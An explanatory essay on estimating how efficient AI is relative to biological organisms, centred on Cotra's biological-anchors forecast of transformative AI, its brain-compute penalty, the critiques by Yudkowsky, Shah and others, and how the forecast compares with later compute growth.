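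Here, the two measures suit different questions, and so do the two dates. An analyst who wants to know how efficiently the first aeroplane moved its weight can discard six of the eight rows, which leaves a range of 0.7 to 1.7 OOM. That range reflects a real disagreement about how to treat wind.

Choices can also be acceptable separately but not together. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the method, therefore advises checking whole combinations. If the analyst had set the rule for wind separately for each flier, the grid would have gained indefensible rows in which the energy the albatross takes from the wind is not counted while the aeroplane gets credit for flying in still air. The guide also distinguishes defensible options, each of which a reviewer would accept alone, from options that are equivalent for the question at hand.

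A justified row shows only that its result is possible, so an even split of rows around 2 OOM does not mean that a gap above that value is as likely as one below it. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman caution against reading a grid as a set of odds. The number of rows on each side depends on how many options the analyst happened to list, and adding a third way to handle wind would change it without any new evidence about birds.

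A grid also won't settle disagreements about what belongs in it. Rohrer and her colleagues describe two teams who ran specification curves on the same surveys of teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. One team concluded that any association was small. The other disputed some of the choices, looked specifically at girls and social media, and found a substantial negative association.

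### Refusing to give a single score

Some comparisons are better reported as several numbers than combined into one. One design dominates another if it is no worse on any measure and better on at least one. An analyst can report dominance without deciding how many kilograms of cargo a metre of range is worth, because no positive weighting of the measures could reverse the order.

On the two AI Impacts measures, the albatross dominates the Wright Flyer, the 747 and the model plane that crossed the Atlantic. The albatross and the monarch butterfly don't dominate each other, since one is better with mass counted and the other without. The 747 doesn't dominate the Wright Flyer, because the much lighter Flyer went farther per unit of energy. If speed is added as a third measure, the albatross no longer dominates the 747. Solar panels and plants don't dominate each other either, since panels are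 ahead on conversion and plants are ahead on payback, at least if duckweed is used to represent plants.

Dominance becomes rare as measures accumulate. If two designs were evenly matched and each measure were an independent coin toss, the chance that either dominated would be

2 × (1/2)^(number of measures)

That is 50% with two measures, 6% with five and 0.2% with ten. An analyst can therefore avoid a verdict just by adding measures, so the list should contain only properties the job requires. Dominance also gives no number to multiply by, so in forecasting it is a poor substitute for a numerical gap. It is most useful for checking a claim that one side simply wins.

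### A checklist for someone else's survey

| Fault | Sign to look for |
|---|---|
| The two sides do different jobs | The entry names an organ and a machine but no amount of service, duration or conditions |
| The measure decides the winner | The survey gives one ratio per technology, and nobody has tried it with mass added or removed |
| The boundaries don't match | One side's figure started as a price and the other's as calories |
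| The date of parity is missing | Every machine is a current model, however long ago it first matched the organism |
| The cases were convenient | There is no list of rejected cases, and no entry reads "not yet" |
| The average is of ratios | Swapping the top and bottom of each ratio changes the winner |
| Unlike gaps are pooled | Energy in use and energy of manufacture share one average |
| One case carries the result | The average comes without a spread, or shifts sharply when one row goes |
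| The table has drifted from its working | An entry can't be reproduced from the notes, or has no notes |
| Only one path was tried | Every choice has a reason, but no result appears for the alternative |

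## Applying the method to brains and AI

Cotra estimated that the human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s and that a transformative model would need about 10^16. In effect, she set the efficiency gap between AI and the brain at 1 order of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes her framework as treating computing power as a key bottleneck to AI progress. The forecast is the year in which some developer can afford the computing power the model requires, which depends partly on the efficiency gap.

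### Why Cotra chose one order of magnitude

The brain's 10^15 FLOP/s has to be converted into the FLOP/s that a machine would need with the algorithms of a particular year. Because the brain's figure is the same every year, a forecaster in 1980 would otherwise have arrived at the same requirement as one in 2020, even though forty years of better algorithms had reduced the computation needed.

Cotra considered Christiano's survey, which suggested a penalty of 2–3 OOM. She also compared AI models with animals whose brains do a similar amount of computing. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, used about as much computation as a bee's brain, and she thought it reasonable to call the two about equally sophisticated. The language model GPT-3 used somewhat more computation than a bee's brain and seemed more sophisticated. These comparisons suggested little or no penalty. She also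 thought a useful AI could do without many of the skills that brains evolved for, and guessed that this gave the machine an advantage of about 1 OOM.

Her final figure was a judgement, and she widened the range of uncertainty around it by 2 OOM to allow for that. The bee comparison is especially loose, because "sophisticated" has no unit and neither AlphaStar nor a bee can do the other's task, whether playing StarCraft or finding flowers. But the comparison could still reveal a very large mistake. Cotra argued that if her estimates of training compute were 10 OOM too low, the models of 2020 should have been nowhere near the abilities of a fruit fly. If they were 10 OOM too high, the models should have been as capable as primates or large birds.

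The bee comparison also improves on Christiano's table by counting FLOP on both sides. His processor row treats FLOP/s as the performance obtained from an input of watts, but in Cotra's adjustment FLOP/s is the input and thinking is the performance. None of Christiano's rows measures how much computation a machine needs to do a brain's job. Using them to estimate this assumes that engineers fall about as far short of evolution in designing algorithms as they do in designing pumps and sensors.

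### From a penalty to a delay

Training is the process of adjusting a model until it performs well, and it takes far more compute than running the model for a moment. For her main anchors, Cotra estimated it with this formula:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^*α*

*F* is the model's FLOP/s when it runs at human speed. *H* is the effective horizon, the number of seconds the model must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The rest of the formula, *K* × *P*^*α*, is the number of rounds of feedback the model needs, with *K* and *α* estimated from existing models.

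She assumed that larger models have proportionally more parameters, with *P* about one-thirtieth of *F*. The penalty therefore enters the formula twice:

training FLOP ∝ *F* × *F*^*α* = *F*^(1 + *α*)

Cotra's middle value for *α* was about 0.8, so a model that needs ten times the FLOP/s needs 10^1.8, or about 63 times, as much training compute. A bigger model uses more compute every second and also has to train for more seconds. Cotra rounds this to two orders of magnitude more training compute for each order of magnitude of penalty.

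The delay depends on how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is the amount that a developer can afford, adjusted upward as better algorithms make each FLOP go further. Each OOM of penalty delays the forecast by

delay in years = 1.8 / log₁₀ (yearly growth)

If effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, the delay is 3.2 years. The delay is longer if developers stop increasing their spending. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years and the compute needed for a given task to halve every two to three years. Those two trends alone would make effective compute grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year, and each order of magnitude of penalty would add roughly seven and a half years.

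Cotra used six biological anchors and did not adjust them all in the same way:

| Anchor | Penalty | Median training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 1 OOM on FLOP/s, entering twice | 10^31 |
| The same, horizon of minutes to days | 1 OOM on FLOP/s, entering twice | 3 × 10^34 |
| The same, horizon of hours to years | 1 OOM on FLOP/s, entering twice | 10^38 |
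| Genome | 1 OOM on FLOP/s, entering once | 3 × 10^33 |
| Human lifetime | 3 OOM on training FLOP | 10^27 |
| Evolution | None at the median | 10^41 |

The genome anchor fixes the number of parameters at 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. A less efficient model therefore needs more computation per second, but not more data.

The lifetime anchor starts from 10^24 FLOP, the total for a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra raised that by 3 orders of magnitude, "somewhat arbitrarily". One of her reasons was an analogy with Christiano's table. She compared a brain's FLOP/s to the energy an organ uses in operation, and a lifetime of learning to the energy needed to make the organ. She took Christiano's gaps to be 1–3 orders of magnitude for operation and 3–5 for manufacture. The analogy is weak support because the manufacturing gaps are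 based on prices converted into energy.

Her evidence about data was better. GPT-3 trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading. OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, trained on 200 lifetimes of experience, and AlphaStar on 10,000. By these figures, machines are 2 to 4 orders of magnitude behind people at learning from experience, which would justify a shift of about 3 orders of magnitude even without the comparisons to kidneys and solar panels.

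The table of organs and machines also influenced which anchors Cotra believed. The lifetime anchor would be most plausible if a transformative model needed only 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP/s, thousands of times less than a brain. She thought this unlikely, partly because it didn't fit the evidence from other technologies.

### Comparing chips with brains

The hardware comparison can use real machines on the AI side. Christiano credited the V100 processor with 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s for 300 W and the brain with 10^15 FLOP/s for 20 W, which gives his unadjusted gap of 2.5 OOM. He attributed 1.5 OOM of the gap to the silicon and the other 1 OOM to arranging the computation in a way that is easier to program.

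Nobody has measured the brain's FLOP/s. Joe Carlsmith's report for Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, also gave a median estimate of about 10^15 for the FLOP/s needed to run a model that does what the brain does. He stressed that no single figure is uniquely equivalent to the brain. Cotra's working range of 10^13 to 10^16 FLOP/s is wider than the difference between several generations of chips, and it puts the V100's gap anywhere from 0.5 to 3.5 OOM.

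Newer chips have narrowed the gap. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, has a rated speed of about 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and a power rating of about 1,000 W. Against a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s, its gap is 1.4 OOM. The V100's gap, also using rated speed (about 10^14 FLOP/s), is 2.2 OOM. The gap therefore shrank by 0.8 OOM in seven years, slower than the 1 OOM every five years that Christiano estimated for the period before 2018.

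To compare building costs, he uses the nutritional content of animal brains to estimate that the tissue in a human brain embodies about 2 kWh. Matching one brain takes twenty V100s. He guesses that each costs $3,000 to manufacture, for a total of $60,000, or 1.2 million kWh at his usual rate. This gives his gap of nearly 6 OOM.

The gap is different again when measured in dollars. Coefficient Giving put a V100 at about $10,000 for 10^14 FLOP/s, so matching the brain's FLOP/s would have taken ten of them, or $100,000. With the penalty in Cotra's model, it would have taken a hundred, or $1 million. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku cost about $1 billion and ran at 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 400 times the brain's estimated rate. Machines had therefore passed the brain in raw computing power by 2020, but AI still couldn't do most of what people do. Parity on the key input came before parity in ability,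 as it did with engines in Kokotajlo's account of flight.

Running Cotra's model at 10^16 FLOP/s would take 200 V100s at Christiano's speed per chip, and they would draw 60 kW. That is 3,000 times the brain's power, or 3.5 orders of magnitude, of which the hardware gap accounts for 2.5 and the algorithmic penalty for 1.

Such a gap may matter little to a buyer. At $0.10 per kWh, 60 kW costs $6 an hour. In a comment on *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers*, a reader argued that even 10,000 times the brain's power would cost less than the local minimum wage of $14.25 an hour. With a 20 W brain, the electricity would actually cost $20 an hour, and the reader later lowered the multiple to 1,000, which costs $2. The argument still holds, because electricity is so cheap compared with skilled labour that an AI can be three orders of magnitude less efficient than a brain and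 still be worth running.

### Food, electricity and upbringing

The brain uses 20 W, which it gets from food, but it can't work without the rest of the body. The whole body uses about 80 W by Christiano's figure. Counting everything, including home heating, driving and purchases, an American uses energy at an average rate of about 9 kW. An analyst can therefore choose 20, 80 or 9,000 W for the same hour of human thought, so the human side of the comparison alone can vary by 2.7 OOM.

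A well-known result in the machine's favour uses the widest boundary. Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans*, estimated that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less carbon dioxide per page of text than a human writer. For the human, they counted a person's average emissions over the time spent writing the page. For the AI, they counted the electricity for the request and a share of the training.

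The calculation measures how much a society emits per hour of a person's time. It is much less useful for estimating how emissions change when someone has a chatbot write a page, because the writer still lives in a heated house and eats dinner. The saving is mostly the emissions from powering the writer's computer, minus whatever the person emits while doing something else. If the boundary includes a writer's whole way of life, the matching boundary for AI would include the offices and commutes of the people who build and run it.

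Manufacturing energy also depends on whether learning is included. A brain running at 20 W for a billion seconds uses about 5,600 kWh, nearly 3,000 times the energy in its tissue. If the product is a trained adult brain, producing it takes 5,600 kWh, and the manufacturing gap with twenty V100s falls from nearly 6 orders of magnitude to 2.3. But the chips are untrained when manufactured, so the machine's total has to include the energy used for training as well.

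Training a model could take far more compute than running a single copy of it. On Cotra's lowest estimate for a brain-sized network, training takes 10^31 FLOP. A copy running at 10^16 FLOP/s would need 10^15 seconds, or about 32 million years, to use that much. But developers can copy a trained model, and 32 million copies would use as much in a year. Nobody can copy a brain, so every person has to learn to read from the beginning. The efficiency of AI relative to people therefore depends on how many copies are in use, a complication that doesn't arise with hearts or aeroplanes.

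### Go, chess and forecasting

AI has already matched people at some tasks, so the gap at parity can be checked there. Go is the clearest case, because DeepMind published power ratings for the hardware that successive versions of its program AlphaGo used in play:

| Version | Opponent it beat | Power | Gap with a 20 W brain (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, October 2015 | Fan Hui, European champion | 40,000 W | 3.3 |
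| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles | 10,000 W | 2.7 |
| AlphaGo Master, May 2017 | Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world | 1,000 W | 1.7 |

The gap fell by 1.6 orders of magnitude in 19 months, while the program also became a stronger player. Dating parity to the win over Lee Sedol gives a gap ten times as large as dating it to the win over Ke Jie 14 months later. None of these figures include training.

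The later figure is probably more relevant for Cotra's purpose, because her requirement allows researchers two to five years to work on the problem. The gap is measured in watts, so it reflects improvements in both chips and algorithms. The 2015 version ran on graphics processors, while the later ones ran on chips Google had designed for AI.

Chess makes it possible to separate the gains from software from the gains from hardware. *Biological Anchors* quotes a comment in which Christiano compares Fritz, which won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995, with the much later program Stockfish 8. With the later software, a team could have won in 1995 using about 50 times less compute than the winner did. With later hardware, it could have won while spending far less than a thousandth as much on compute. Software therefore contributed 1.7 orders of magnitude and hardware well over 3, so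 hardware seems much more important.

The result changes if the target is the level of play in 2015, because the efficiency gap between the two programs depends on how well they have to play. In practice, no realistic amount of hardware would bring Fritz's algorithms up to that level, so software looks far more important than hardware.

This complicates forecasts that express better algorithms as a multiple of compute. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, asked whether a traditional search program could match AlphaGo, or a 1960s chatbot could match GPT-3, with any reasonable advantage in compute. Mark Xu, another researcher, answered that more compute helps each algorithm only within a certain range. Within an old algorithm's range, a new one may save only a modest factor of compute, but it keeps improving with more compute long after the old one has stalled. If Xu is right, a penalty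 of 1 OOM can be accurate for modest abilities and meaningless for harder ones, because at some level of difficulty more compute no longer improves the algorithms of 2020.

It can be hard to say when a machine reached parity at a task such as forecasting. Suppose an AI system won a forecasting contest open to people and machines, but could only tie with a panel of ten professional forecasters who pooled their answers. If the reference is one good forecaster, the system has reached parity and the human side of the comparison is a single brain. Using the panel as the reference puts ten brains in the denominator, which changes the gap by an order of magnitude.

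### Yudkowsky's 20-watt objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach. Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who has long argued that advanced AI is dangerous, wrote the essay as a dialogue with earlier forecasters. The first is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second and predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match that speed. Supercomputers did so on schedule, in 2008, but human-level AI had not arrived by 2010.

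Yudkowsky's central argument compares computation with energy. The brain runs on about 20 W, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply 20 W to a computer, because brains and computers use energy so differently. They also use computation differently, and Yudkowsky thinks matching FLOP/s seems more reasonable only because people know less about how brains and future AI use computation. He thinks that the compute AI needs depends on how well its builders understand intelligence, and that the brain's compute is almost no guide to that.

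Yudkowsky also doubts that a penalty is inevitable. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do in parallel what a chip can do one step after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse isn't generally true, so some tasks that need a vast number of neurons may need relatively few operations on a chip. He is confident that someone who really understood the problem could build a mind that uses fewer operations than the brain. The gap would then be negative, as it is for solar conversion.

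Holden Karnofsky, then a chief executive of Open Philanthropy, where Cotra wrote her report, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique attacked assumptions the report explicitly avoids. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the more modest use of setting rough limits on when AI might arrive. Kosoy stated the logic of an upper bound more precisely in the discussion that *Biological Anchors* quotes. Engineers will match biology once they have the same compute if biology uses the best possible algorithm, and sooner if it uses a worse one. The argument assumes that researchers quickly find the best algorithm for whatever compute they have, and that performance varies smoothly with compute. Kosoy doubted that this smooth relation would hold across very different algorithms.

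Carl Shulman, another researcher, answered the energy comparison indirectly by arguing that compute drives progress. He argued that the compute available for AI had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, and that much of the progress in software came from having more compute to experiment with. Power did not drive progress in the same way. Computers used more than 20 W long before they could do anything clever, and researchers were never held back by a lack of power.

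Energy is a poor predictor for a reason that applies less, if at all, to compute. Even energy sets a loose limit, because an AI that needed a billion times the brain's power would draw 20 GW, and probably nobody would pay to run it. The objection weakens the central estimate much more than it weakens the limit. A scarce resource may limit when AI arrives, but that doesn't make the brain's use of it a good estimate of the machine's. To support that estimate, Cotra needed evidence that the gap between organisms and machines is usually small, so the argument again depends on Christiano's seven technologies.

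In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, Scott Alexander concluded that more compute had kept producing better AI in a fairly predictable way since 2020. This supports Cotra on this point over Yudkowsky, who had expected new ideas to make calculations like hers obsolete. But Yudkowsky had also said that her forecast was probably too late, and he seems to have been right about that.

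### Shah's tests for a constant gap

The commenter who called the constant gap "quite intuition-bending" was Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. In December 2025, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he listed what would make him believe in the gap much more:

- a fixed method, including a rule for which measures the claim covers
- more precise estimates
- more cases
- stability over time
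- a theory that explains why the gap should be constant
- a check that the theory supports the way forecasters apply the gap to AI

Shah couldn't have repeated Christiano's analysis while staying faithful to the original intuitions, so he relied on Christiano's choice of measures. The flight comparisons show how much depends on that choice. The evidence on stability is worse, because processors have improved much faster than aeroplanes or cameras.

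Shah's last test deserves more attention than it gets. He asked why a forecaster should compare the sizes of the brain and a neural network rather than the compute each uses in learning. Cotra did both, and her medians for a brain-sized network are ten thousand to a hundred billion times her median for the lifetime anchor. Anyone proposing a theory of the gap between machines and organisms would have to explain which comparison it applies to. Shah's sketch of a theory, that the gap reflects how thoroughly evolution and engineers have each searched for designs, doesn't obviously favour either comparison.

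He didn't blame Open Philanthropy for leaving this work undone, writing that few people could do it and that many of them had more important things to do. He also argued that weak evidence can justify a large change of mind in someone who had almost no evidence before. Another commenter in the same discussion disagreed, arguing that an explanation may be the clearest one available only because nobody has thought of the right one yet, and that adding one unlikely explanation to the list shouldn't change anyone's overall view very much.

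The case for a constant gap is still weak by Shah's own criteria, so it is more important to know how much the forecast depended on the gap being constant.

### How the forecast has fared

Cotra's median estimate for when a developer could train a transformative model was 2052, which now looks about twenty years too late. According to Astral Codex Ten, serious estimates by early 2026 ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and her model had given less than a 10% chance that AI would arrive as early as the median forecaster then expected.

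Alexander traced most of the error to growth in effective compute. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 update of her model, had expected it to grow about 3.6 times a year, but the actual rate was 10.7, according to figures from Epoch AI. Their forecasts were close on spending and the price of computation, but they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She lengthened that to two or three years because she thought a transformative task would be harder to improve on. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where researchers have more left to discover. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on her estimate of algorithmic progress than on any other main part of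 the model.

A rough calculation shows how the penalty compares with that error. Take her middle horizon, which needs 3 × 10^34 FLOP of training, start from the roughly 10^23 that GPT-3 used in 2020, and let effective compute grow at a constant rate. The year in which it reaches the requirement is

2020 + log₁₀ (training FLOP / 10^23) / log₁₀ (yearly growth)

| Penalty on FLOP/s | Training FLOP needed | Year at 3.6 times a year | Year at 10.7 times a year |
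|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10^32 | 2037 | 2029 |
| 1 OOM (Cotra) | 3 × 10^34 | 2041 | 2031 |
| 2 OOM | 2 × 10^36 | 2044 | 2033 |
| 3 OOM | 10^38 | 2047 | 2035 |

Cotra's actual median is later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow as spending reached its limits. In the table, correcting the growth rate brings the forecast forward by about ten years, while removing the penalty altogether brings it forward by only two to four. The result of 2031 is close to that of a fuller recalculation by John Crox, who put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model and got 2030.

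In another sense, the two errors are related. The penalty estimates how far the algorithms of 2020 were behind the brain, and algorithmic progress is the speed at which they catch up. At the expected 30% a year, algorithms would take about 16 years to make up the 1.8 OOM of training compute that the penalty adds. At 200% a year, they would take less than four. Cotra's guess at the size of the gap may have been good for 2020, but if the gap closes that fast, its size is little help in predicting the year the machine arrives.

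Shah instead thinks the forecast was too late mainly because it left out AI speeding up AI research before transformative AI arrives. Davidson's update added that effect and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In February 2026, Alexander thought the effect had barely begun. If so, it can't explain why progress was already so far ahead of the forecast. The growth figures support Alexander's view for the years up to 2025, although AI speeding up research could well explain more of the difference later.

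The penalty remains almost untested because nobody knows how many FLOP/s a transformative model needs, and evidence is only now becoming possible. If effective compute grows 10.7 times a year, it reaches about 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms in 2026. That is well past the lifetime anchor's 10^27 FLOP, so a shift of 3 OOM was probably too small for that anchor. It is also almost exactly what the shortest horizon would need with no penalty. If AI has still not become transformative in a few years, that would count against the combination of a short horizon and no penalty, but it wouldn't show which of the two was wrong.

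Some forecasters have stopped using the brain for this purpose. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that predicts when AI will be able to replace a company's human programmers. The model sets the compute requirement from time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that rates tasks by how long they take a human expert. This method extrapolates from what machines can already do, so it needs no estimate of the brain's FLOP/s and no efficiency penalty, but it still needs a good estimate of the rate of progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that the software predictions she made on 14 January 2026 already seemed much too conservative within about a month.
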